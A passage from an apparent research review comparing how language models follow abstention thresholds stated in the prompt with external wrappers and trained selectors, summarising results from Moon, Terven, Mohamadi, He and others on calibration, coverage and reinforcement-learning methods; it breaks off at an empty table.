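The later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* attributes the failures to an inability to combine skills the models already have. This is well supported for the final step, since the models handled the gamble almost perfectly when it was their only task. But the gamble comes with a stated probability, 1 in 4, so it doesn't test whether the models can estimate their own chances of being right. On GPQA they mostly could not, and even in the chain, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 30 percentage points and every model scored below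 0 at both high penalties.

Giving the third call a confidence taken from a different question would help separate better decisions from more frequent abstention. If the score barely changed, the chain's gain would come from abstaining more and not from the confidence, which is what GPT-4o mini's results suggest. GPT-4o's score should change, because the model bases its decision on the confidence it is given. Even then, the result wouldn't show that the model consults any estimate of its own when it answers in a single reply, because the chain puts the number in its prompt.

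I-CALM gives less support to the idea of combining skills. Its format puts the answer or "I don't know" before the confidence, but asking for the confidence raised coverage from 25% to 56%. GPT-5 mini could not have applied a rule to a number it hadn't yet written, so the request must have changed how it approached the question. The principles also lowered coverage without adding any information about the payoffs.

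Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before replying, so they can take all three steps without being prompted to. Wu and colleagues tested two early ones, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA at a penalty of 8. Stating the scores moved o3-mini from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.68 to −1.41. Splitting the decision into separate steps raised them to −0.52 and −0.23. Neither model had used the scores well on its own, and even with the split, both did worse than they would have by never answering.

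Their stepwise results at a penalty of 4 look unreliable. The two models scored −2.74 and −2.72, far below the −0.50 and −0.49 they got without mention of the scores. Random guessing would earn −2.75, so the cause is more likely an error in extracting or grading the answers than bad decisions.

Both models date from January 2025. Wang and colleagues ran two newer models with thinking turned on, and these also answered too often at high penalties. Zong and colleagues set GPT-5 mini to minimal reasoning effort, which leaves it little room to work through the steps, so their results can't show whether current reasoning models would still gain from a chain.

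## Open models tested on the same questions and answers

Neither frontier experiment compared the questions a model chose to answer with those a wrapper would select at the same coverage. Commercial providers mostly withhold the probabilities needed to compute P(True), but anyone who runs an open model can read them. Moon did so in a November 2026 preprint, the most direct comparison available between telling a model the threshold and applying it from outside.

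The main tests cover 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from four fully open model families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) and have 3 to 8 billion parameters. From each family, Moon tested the version fine-tuned on example replies, the version trained further on preferences between replies, and the released model. Moon also ran exploratory checks on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions were 1,000 items from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the comparison with the wrapper used 500 of them, 250 from each set.

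Each model received the questions under several prompts. One told it never to abstain and to make its best guess, which the wrapper then releases or withholds. Another used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and states that an abstention earns t. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given their grading prompt, marked each reply as right, wrong or not attempted.

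With only that wording, all 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline at t = 0.75. On the penalty scale, the released OLMo 3 did best with −0.23, and the earliest SmolLM3 checkpoint did worst with −1.08. A low score doesn't show what went wrong, because a model has to meet three requirements to follow a stated threshold:

- it treats abstaining as an available reply,
- it can apply the threshold to a probability,
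- it has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and uses it.

Moon tested each of these separately.

### Naming the reply

In full, the "I abstain" line that Moon added to the prompt reads: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates of the 12 checkpoints:

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
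| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points. Both changes are in the wrong direction, since a stricter standard should produce more abstentions.

At 93%, abstention has little room to rise, so the flat rate could be a ceiling effect. But four of the exploratory models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the same increase in t raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

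Other changes of wording also had large effects on abstention. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt gave the rule as point penalties, on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases, and on 9% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. When the prompt permitted "I don't know" but gave no threshold, they abstained on 55%. Abstention at one fixed standard ranged from 9% to 91% depending on the phrasing, while moving the standard from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than 6 percentage points.

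The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and Moon's design can't separate their effects. Naming the reply seems more likely to matter, since asking for short replies lowered abstention and allowing "I don't know" raised it. The effect of such a line also depends on the model. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of PopQA questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

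Flat abstention can be correct. If a model's confidence in nearly all its answers is below 50%, it should decline them at every threshold from 0.5 up. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at all of these thresholds, and its best guesses on those were right only 32% of the time. If it could not distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones, declining all 483 was the best it could do.

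Without the line, OLMo 3 accounted for most of the decisions that switched back from abstaining to answering as t rose. Its three checkpoints switched back on 30% to 40% of questions, compared with at most 9% for the other families. Some of this switching is probably noise. When Moon sampled the released model five times on each of 100 questions at t = 0.75, all five decisions agreed on only 45 questions, so a small change to the prompt could easily flip many of the others.

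### A wrapper around the same models

Moon's wrapper recalibrates the P(True) of the model's best guess by isotonic regression and releases the guess if the corrected score is above t. The labels came from the test questions themselves, which were split into five parts so that the correction for each question used only labels from the other four. This favours the wrapper, since a developer rarely has labels that match future questions so closely.

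The table compares it with the instructed models, all using the "I abstain" line. On this scoring scale, abstaining earns t, and "gain" is how much a score exceeds that of always abstaining.

| t | Answered, instructed | Answered, wrapper | Right, instructed | Right, wrapper | Gain, instructed | Gain, wrapper | Wrapper's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.067 |
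| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.006 |

("Right" is the share of the answers given. All figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints.)

The wrapper clearly wins at t = 0.5, where the interval for its advantage is 0.049 to 0.082 and all 12 checkpoints show the advantage. At 0.75 the interval is −0.004 to 0.010, so the result is open. Moon doesn't read this as a tie, because 0.010 is nearly as large as the wrapper's whole gain over never answering. At 0.9 the advantage is above 0 (0.001 to 0.011), but regrading about three replies per checkpoint in the instructed models' favour would eliminate it. On the penalty scale the three advantages are 0.134, 0.016 and 0.063.

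A perfect selector, which answers exactly when the best guess is right, would gain 0.237 at t = 0.5, 0.119 at 0.75 and 0.047 at 0.9. The wrapper achieved only about 39%, 10% and 2% of these gains. P(True) separates right from wrong answers moderately well in these models (AUROC 0.66 to 0.83), but this is rarely enough to pick out answers that are 90% likely to be right.

Moon added this comparison after seeing the main results, though the method was fixed before the analysis ran.

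### More answers, not better-chosen ones

The two policies answered very different numbers of questions at t = 0.5, so Moon compared them at equal coverage. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered an average of 37 of the 500 questions. For each model, Moon selected the same number of questions with the highest P(True) and scored both sets on the same best guesses, so that only the choice of questions differed.

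| t | Right, questions the model chose | Right, questions P(True) chose | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.9% | 88.7% | +3.8 points (−4.7 to +10.8) |
| 0.75 | 85.3% | 87.3% | +2.0 points (−5.9 to +8.6) |
| 0.9 | 84.7% | 86.9% | +2.1 points (−5.6 to +10.0) |

Random choice would have given 47%, so the instructed models chose far better than chance. Their choices were not clearly better or worse than P(True)'s at any threshold. At t = 0.5, selection accounted for −0.0002 points of the total gap of 0.067.

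Nearly all of the wrapper's advantage came from answering more questions. It answered an extra 39% of the questions, and by the figures in the earlier table, about 69% of those extra answers were right. That accuracy makes them worth giving at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.75, which is why the advantage almost disappears at the stricter threshold. These models are like Model A in the earlier example, but with the error reversed. They rank their answers about as well as the wrapper does, but they abstain too often at t = 0.5.

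Matching at 7% coverage is weak evidence because the 37 questions answered out of 500 are the easiest ones, and two policies can agree on those and still differ on the rest. It can't show how well the models would choose if they answered 46% of the questions. Tulu 3 after preference training answered the most questions of any checkpoint, 147 at t = 0.75, and its choices were 9.5 points more accurate than those of P(True) (interval 2.4 to 15.5). An earlier Tulu 3 checkpoint beat P(True) by 15.8 points. No checkpoint had an interval entirely in P(True)'s favor. Moon didn't correct these intervals for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

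The models' choices under this line give little sign of unused knowledge, at least on the questions they were willing to answer.

### Selection regret

Without the "I abstain" line, most of the checkpoints answered too many questions. Moon used selection regret to measure whether they declined the right ones. Selection regret is how many more right answers the model gives up than P(True) would at the same coverage, expressed as a fraction. In the worked example, Model B declined 60 questions at random and lost about 34 right answers, while declining the 60 weakest would have lost 22. Model A's regret was 0.

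With the main grader, the average regret against P(True) was +0.068 (interval 0.012 to 0.122), which suggests that the decisions left some of P(True)'s information unused. But regret ranged from −0.290 to +0.188 across checkpoints, and the average shifted when Moon handled answers that differed between prompts in another way.

That problem arises because regret judges a declined question by the model's best guess under a different prompt. Suppose a model correctly guesses "St. Louis" when told never to abstain. Under the stated threshold it would have said "Chicago", and so it declines. Regret counts this as a correct answer withheld, although the answer it would have given was wrong. Moon ran two checks. One kept only the questions on which the model gave the same answer with no rule as when told to guess. The other scored the questions the model did answer by the answers it gave. Moon repeated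 all this with P(IK), the probability the model puts on "yes" when asked, before answering, whether it knows the answer.

| Selection regret against | Main analysis | Same answer in both prompts | Answers scored as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.068 | +0.013 | +0.148 |
| P(IK) | −0.059 | +0.079 | +0.021 |

The regret against P(True) varies by a factor of more than ten, and the regret against P(IK) changes sign.

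The results also depended on the grader. Moon's alternative was a fixed rule that counts a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know". OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 abstained later in the reply or in other forms, so the rule counted almost all their abstentions as answers. Under this rule, only four checkpoints had enough abstentions to measure. On those four, replacing the main grader with the rule raised the regret against P(True) from +0.097 to +0.296 and against P(IK) from +0.002 to +0.172.

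The main grader deserves more trust than the fixed rule. In an audit of 300 hand-labelled replies, a Claude model labelled the same replies independently, and Moon settled the eight disagreements between the two sets of labels. The main grader agreed with the final labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for the rule. Where the grader and the rule disagreed, the grader was right 87% of the time and the rule 10%. Still, a measure that depends this much on coding and answer drift can't support the claim that a model ignores what it knows. The "I abstain" line removes most of the coding problem. With it, the two graders disagreed about whether the model had abstained on only 0.4% of replies.

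Stated confidence matches the decisions even less closely. In the OLMo and Tulu checkpoints, 84% to 100% of the stated values were 90% or higher. The released OLMo 3 declined 65% of questions at t = 0.75 after stating more than 75% confidence in its guess, which is the opposite of the mismatch in RiskEval. Declining was the better response, since only about a third of its guesses on the 500 questions were right. Tulu 3's decisions matched its stated confidence on 96% of questions, but only because it almost always stated high confidence and almost always answered.

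Comparing the three training stages suggests that the probabilities models assign to their answers don't drive the decision to answer. On multiple-choice questions, preference training raised overconfidence by 9.3 points on average while accuracy barely changed. It moved AUROC by at most 0.016 in either direction, so it made the probabilities more extreme while barely changing how they ranked the answers, which recalibration can correct. If these probabilities drove the decision to answer, scores under the stated threshold should have fallen after this training, but they improved in all four model families.

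### Supplying the probability

Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold by giving them a question, their own best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The stated probabilities ran from 20% to 95%, and the thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Moon's responsiveness score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.039). The scale is harsh on gradual responses, though. A model whose decisions switch at exactly the right places, but switch gently, can score 0.22 or even 0.05. So the places where they switch are worth a look. These are the stated probabilities at which three of the released models were equally likely to answer or abstain:

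| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 moved their cut-offs in the right direction, but only about a third to a half as far as the rule required. Tulu 3's cut-offs fell as the threshold rose, and with them it would have accepted every probability that Moon supplied. OLMo 2 barely reacted to the stated probability, so its cut-offs are not meaningful.

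The OLMo 3 models give the clearest result because their decisions depended almost entirely on the supplied number rather than on their own P(True). Their low score is consistent with a failure to apply the threshold, though Moon notes that the test cannot rule out other causes. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about equally on both numbers.

When the prompt omitted the question and said only that the model had a candidate answer to some quiz question, average responsiveness rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. This resembles the models' success with the four-box gamble in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* Small models seem able to compare a probability with a threshold in the abstract, but seem to fail when the prompt includes an actual question and answer.

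### Larger open models

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters) did much better with a supplied probability, with responsiveness scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Both had a way to abstain, could apply a threshold to a number, and had a P(True) that ranked their answers well (AUROC 0.88 and 0.85). By elimination, these two models look like the best candidates for having a usable estimate and not using it.

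Scoring their decisions on the same answers as the wrapper's weakens that case. The table gives scores at t = 0.75, where always abstaining earns 0.75:

| Model | Stated threshold only | With "I abstain" line | Same decisions, scored on best guesses | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.810 |
| Phi-4 | 0.719 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.826 |
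| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.734 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.757 |

Phi-4 trails the wrapper by 0.038 on its own replies but leads by 0.008 when both policies use its best guesses. Its choice of which questions to answer was fine, but its bare answers were about 8 points less accurate than its best guesses on the same questions, perhaps because the line left no room for reasoning. Using best guesses for both policies removes nearly half of the gap for Qwen3-14B.

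Given just the stated threshold, OLMo 2 32B was the only model in the study that scored clearly above always abstaining, and it narrowly beat the wrapper. It wasn't following the threshold either, since it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions as t rose. It declined about a third of the questions regardless of t, mostly the right ones to decline, and this happened to work well at t = 0.75. These are point estimates on 500 questions, and Moon ran the 32B models at reduced numerical precision, which on its own lowered the released OLMo 3's score by 0.024.

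Terven and colleagues provide an independent check on Qwen3-14B. Before any training, they put six different thresholds to it on the same 200 TriviaQA questions, and compared its coverage with that of a filter on recalibrated P(True):

| t | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 78% | 78.5% | 78% | 77% | 75.5% | 75% |
| Filter | 46.5% | 41% | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

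Between 43% and 45% of the instructed model's answers were wrong at every threshold. The model answered about three quarters of the questions, even though the prompt named the abstention reply and included an example of it. With Moon's instruction, it answered about a third. Wording can't explain all of that difference, because half of Moon's questions came from the harder PopQA. Changing the threshold had little effect in either study.

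Terven and colleagues didn't match the methods' coverage, but their larger test of 2,000 questions allows a rough comparison. Averaged over t = 0.65 and 0.85, the instructed model answered 79% of the questions and a filter on raw P(True) answered 71%. But the filter gave slightly more correct answers (45.7% of all questions against 45.3%), so the instructed model's additional answers were, in effect, all errors. The prompts may explain part of this difference, because the filter's answers came from a prompt that forbade abstaining.

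### When the labels come from other questions

The wrapper's win at t = 0.5 relied on labels from the test questions. With labels from TriviaQA, it scored below both always abstaining and the instructed models on PopQA at t = 0.75, and only about half of the answers it released were right. With labels from PopQA, it released 11% of its answers on TriviaQA at t = 0.75 and roughly matched the instructed models, and at t = 0.5 it beat them by 0.104.

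Recalibration never changes the order of the answers, so the entire loss came from a misplaced cut-off. A given P(True) means a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA, much as a confidence of 0.6 did in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues. Labels from the wrong source also mislead a developer who uses them to choose a prompt. At t = 0.5, TriviaQA labels favoured the plain stated threshold for 10 of the 12 checkpoints, but this choice did worse than the transferred wrapper on PopQA.

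Terven and colleagues found the same problem with other data. They calibrated their filter on TriviaQA, where it scored +0.024, averaged over the two thresholds, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it scored −0.031, and 64% of the answers it released were wrong. The instructed model scored −0.141 on TriviaQA and −0.279 on NQ-Open, so the filter did better on both sets, but always abstaining would have beaten it on NQ-Open.

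Raw P(True) was too high to use without recalibration. At t = 0.75, thresholding it gave Moon's 12 checkpoints an average score of 0.650, below the 0.75 for abstaining on every question. Recalibration also needs plenty of labels, even when they are matching labels. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a wrapper calibrated on 100 labelled questions scored −0.042 on the penalty scale, and one calibrated on 200 scored +0.023.

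### How far the results reach

In a single-author preprint, Moon tested short factual questions on models far smaller than those in commercial services. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before the experiments, but the only external timestamp dates from after the models had replied and before any grading. The comparisons most relevant here, with the wrapper and at matched coverage, came later. Moon also fine-tuned models to follow thresholds, with mixed success.

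Letting a model reason first didn't fix the problem in a small trial. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9. At both thresholds, it scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the released OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at t = 0.75, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. The other three released models answered most questions and scored between −1.95 and −2.47 on the penalty scale. Kalai and colleagues gave frontier models the same threshold on the full SimpleQA set, with a different grader, and those models scored between −0.05 and −0.31. The frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's four models did not. Model size may partly explain this difference. In all three families where Moon tested two sizes, the larger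 model responded more to the threshold when given a probability. The response increased from 0.09 to 0.13 in OLMo 3, from 0.01 to 0.25 in OLMo 2 and from 0.15 to 0.46 in Qwen3.

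## Training the decision compared with training the confidence score

Most models were far from following a threshold stated in the prompt. Training might close this gap. A developer can train the decision by stating the threshold in the prompt, scoring each reply by the stated rule, and training the model on those scores. Alternatively, a developer can train the confidence score, teaching the model to attach an accurate probability to each answer and letting an outside program apply the threshold.

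Most of the studies use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. If this training taught a model to follow any threshold it was given, the wrapper would be unnecessary.

### A threshold that training did not teach

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried both routes with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a set of competition mathematics problems. (This group is separate from the ones behind *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* and *BAS*, whose first authors are also called Wu.)

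To train the decision, Wu and colleagues drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and stated it in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. The reward was the usual score at that threshold. In preliminary runs of 60 training steps, the model abstained about equally often whatever t was. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once and dropped the method.

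To train the confidence, they had the model write a probability p beside its answer. The reward averages what a wrapper would earn from that answer and that p over every threshold from 0 to 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, it comes to

c − (p − c)².

A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01. As with BAS, the expected reward is highest when the confidence p equals the chance of being right. After training, a program withholds any answer whose p is below the threshold t.

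Wu and colleagues report ranking and calibration but not utility, though the utility at a penalty of 1 can be calculated from their figures. They give the share of questions on which the program released a right answer or withheld a wrong one at t = 0.5. Subtracting the share of all answers that are wrong, whether released or withheld, gives the utility.

| Model and test | Right when always answering | AUROC | Utility at L = 1, thresholded |
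|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME (100 very hard maths problems) | | | |
| Untrained | 29.1% | 0.715 | −0.37 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 36.1% | 0.786 | −0.25 |
| Trained for confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | +0.18 |
| SimpleQA | | | |
| Untrained | 6.2% | 0.561 | −0.80 |
| Trained for confidence | 5.8% | 0.704 | −0.40 |

On mathematics, training the confidence score turned the wrapper's net loss into a net gain. On SimpleQA, which was unlike anything in the training set, it halved the loss, but never answering would still have been much better. The abstract describes the calibration error on SimpleQA as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.459, the error was close to Gemini's 0.451 but much worse than Grok's 0.307.

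The two approaches were not compared on equal terms. The runs that trained the decision were short and used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares replies to the same question, while the confidence model in the table was trained with PPO. The choice of algorithm affected the results.

### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty. They had first prompted 11 frontier models to maximise the expected score under penalties of up to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none ever abstained, although "I don't know" was a listed option.

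Qwen3-1.7B was trained on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got under 2% wrong and abstained far more on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

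Mohamadi and colleagues ran the comparison with an external threshold on Qwen3.5-4B, using 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For the threshold, they trained one model with RLCR, an earlier method that, like the confidence training above, rewards both correct answers and accurate stated confidence. They released the model's answers when its stated confidence reached L/(1 + L).

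| Penalty | Threshold | RLCR: right / wrong | Model trained for this penalty: right / wrong | Advantage of the trained decision (points per 100 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | +18.6 |

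At a penalty of 5, the two systems answered almost the same share of questions, about 87%, so coverage can't explain that advantage. The specialist either chose which questions to answer a little better or solved them a little more often.

Recalibrating the RLCR model's confidence scores on labelled problems would probably have recovered about 6 points of the specialist's 18.6-point advantage at a penalty of 10. The RLCR results are nearly identical at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, but almost half of the answers released at 0.83 are withheld at 0.91. This suggests that the model stated a few round numbers and gave many of its answers a confidence of 90%. The answers withheld at 0.91 were right about 92% of the time, just enough to be worth releasing at this penalty, and releasing them would have recovered the 6 points. The rest of the advantage seems real, because the specialist answered more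 questions than the wrapper and got a larger share of them right.

Checkpoint selection also favoured the specialists. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each specialist's best checkpoint at its own penalty, using the same problems on which they report results, but they used a single RLCR checkpoint for all five penalties. They acknowledge that a separate test set would have been cleaner.

They also show that, in theory, thresholding the stated confidence at L/(1 + L) gives the same policy as a perfectly trained decision, provided the answers are fixed and the confidence is calibrated. They attribute the specialist's observed advantage to the limits of real training, where a confidence model has to get the probability right everywhere but a specialist only has to get one boundary right.

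A specialist, trained for a single penalty, doesn't follow stated thresholds. At a penalty of 1, the model trained for a penalty of 10 scored 0.62, while the one trained for 1 scored 0.82. So Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the number in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from lowest to highest. Across the specialists, the rise was 34 points. A model trained at a constant 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the model trained on random penalties.

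The average penalty matters because a model that ignores the penalty it is given has exactly the expected reward it would earn under the average. Early in training, the model can therefore make good progress by learning to be equally cautious whatever the penalty, and it gains from reading the penalty only once its behaviour has begun to depend on it.

### A separate model that picks the answers

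Terven and colleagues compared training the decision with training the confidence score on factual questions, using Qwen3-14B. In their reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, where t is the confidence threshold. They trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and ran the main tests at 0.65 and 0.85, which the models had not seen in training. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

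Four versions of the training differed in how many sampled replies they compared at a time, whether each question came with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty in the reward matched the prompt. All four beat the untrained model, largely by answering fewer questions, with coverage falling from 79% to between 28% and 46%. But none of the three planned comparisons between versions showed a consistent gain. The largest average difference, +0.036 (interval −0.022 to +0.084), came from matching the reward to the stated threshold instead of always using 0.75, and the difference was negative for one of the three seeds.

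The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points when the reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points when it didn't.

The other approach left the answering model unchanged. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B as a selector, using 8,000 of the original model's answers that a program had marked right or wrong. The selector reads a question and a proposed answer and outputs a score. They recalibrated the scores on 500 further questions and compared the selector with a filter on the original model's P(True), recalibrated on the same 500 questions.

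Averaged over both thresholds on TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The two thresholds show different kinds of gain:

| Threshold | System | Coverage | Wrong among released answers | Utility (Terven scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | P(True) filter | 40% | 23.0% | +0.048 |
| 0.65 | Learned selector | 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
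| 0.85 | P(True) filter | 0.1% | 0% | +0.0002 |
| 0.85 | Learned selector | 21% | 11.3% | +0.008 |

At 0.65, the filter and the selector have matching coverage, so the gain comes entirely from better selection. At 0.85, the filter released two answers out of 2,000 questions, while the selector found about 400 that were accurate enough to release. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True).

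When Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 labels to correct the old P(True) score, the result was the same as for the ordinary filter. The gain therefore required a component that could learn new ways of judging an answer, not just the labels. It also suggests that P(True) is a weak standard for what can be extracted from a model's weights, so a model that matches a P(True) wrapper may still leave much of that information unused.

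On NQ-Open the selector scored −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but below the 0 for always abstaining, and 43% of its released answers were graded wrong. Some of those grades may be mistaken, because exact matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. After a partial human review, the selector's score rose to −0.004, with an interval that includes 0, so it is unclear whether the selector does better or worse than always abstaining on this dataset.

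Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the worse method in general. Even with fewer questions per run, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took about 24 hours of computing, while the three selector runs took under 2.

### Training a model to copy the wrapper

Moon trained the decision without reinforcement learning, by showing the model the decisions it should make. For 2,276 TriviaQA questions, Moon recalibrated the released OLMo 3's own P(True) and set the target to answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded t and to abstain otherwise. The training examples used t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, plus prompts with no rule or with t = 0, where the target was always to answer. Moon kept thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 for testing.

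The share of questions the model answered did not fall steadily as the threshold rose. It was 17% at t = 0.3 and 31% at t = 0.5, then dropped to 4% at t = 0.6 and 1% at t = 0.75, where the model scored about the same as never answering. At t = 0.9 the model answered nothing. Only 3% of the training examples at t = 0.9 had called for an answer, so the model had been trained on one threshold where it should answer some questions and another where it should almost always abstain. Moon suspects that two thresholds are too few to interpolate from.

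A second version practised at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the order came back:

| Coverage at | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Trained at four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 5% |

As t rose, the new model switched back from abstaining to answering on only 0.1% of questions, down from 14.6%. It also beat always abstaining at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not been trained on. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. At 0.75 the model still did no better than always abstaining. It also failed Moon's stricter test, which required its decisions at an unseen threshold to match the wrapper's decisions at that threshold better than the wrapper's decisions at a neighbouring threshold it had been trained on.

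The wrapper that supplied the training targets did better than the two-threshold model trained on them. A threshold on recalibrated P(True) scored +0.112 at t = 0.5 and +0.036 at t = 0.75 on the penalty scale, but below 0 at t = 0.9.

Training the stated confidence instead went badly on OLMo 3. Two of the three trained copies gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers, so any threshold above that withheld almost every answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, training the decision and training the confidence both worked. At t = 0.75, which the training had not covered, the trained decision scored +0.088 and a threshold on the trained confidence scored +0.074, compared with −0.054 for the untrained model under the stated rule. This was one run on 500 questions, which is too small a test to rank the two methods.

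### A single model that responds to the threshold

He, He and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* to be the first to successfully train one model to follow any stated confidence target without an external rule. They start from the failure of Wu and colleagues, which they attribute to the algorithm.

GRPO takes a group of sampled replies to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In any group with only two distinct rewards, this removes the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and six replies of "I don't know", which score 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Subtracting the average puts the wrong answers at −0.75 and −6.75, so the stricter threshold would push much harder against guessing, but dividing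 by the standard deviation puts both at −1.73. The penalty's size still has some effect in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", but these groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

The method, called RLEC, leaves out the division, so the model receives the full penalty. Because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, the strictest thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. During training, b rises from 0 to 1, so the signal is strong early and stable late.

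He et al. trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On eight test sets, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% at t = 0.1 to 49% at t = 0.9. The rate barely changed for their rerun of the earlier method or for a model trained with a constant penalty of 1. When they put the division back into RLEC, the abstention rate again stopped responding to the threshold.

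This is good evidence about GRPO, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues and Terven and colleagues each used a variant that already leaves out the division and still got a weak response. Terven and colleagues' reward is RLEC's reward with b = 1, and He and colleagues found that fixing b at 1 from the start also prevented the model from telling thresholds apart. The cause is less clear for Mohamadi and colleagues' single model.

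A model can also adjust its answers to a requested accuracy threshold and still miss it. When the 4-billion-parameter model was asked for 90% accuracy, about 81% of its answers were right on average across the eight datasets. On SimpleQA, it missed the target by an average of 38 points and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Only one of the baselines thresholds a confidence score from outside: RLCR, cut at the raw stated confidence. These are the average scores over ten thresholds on the Terven scale, where abstaining earns 0:

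| | Accuracy-only training | RLCR, thresholded | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
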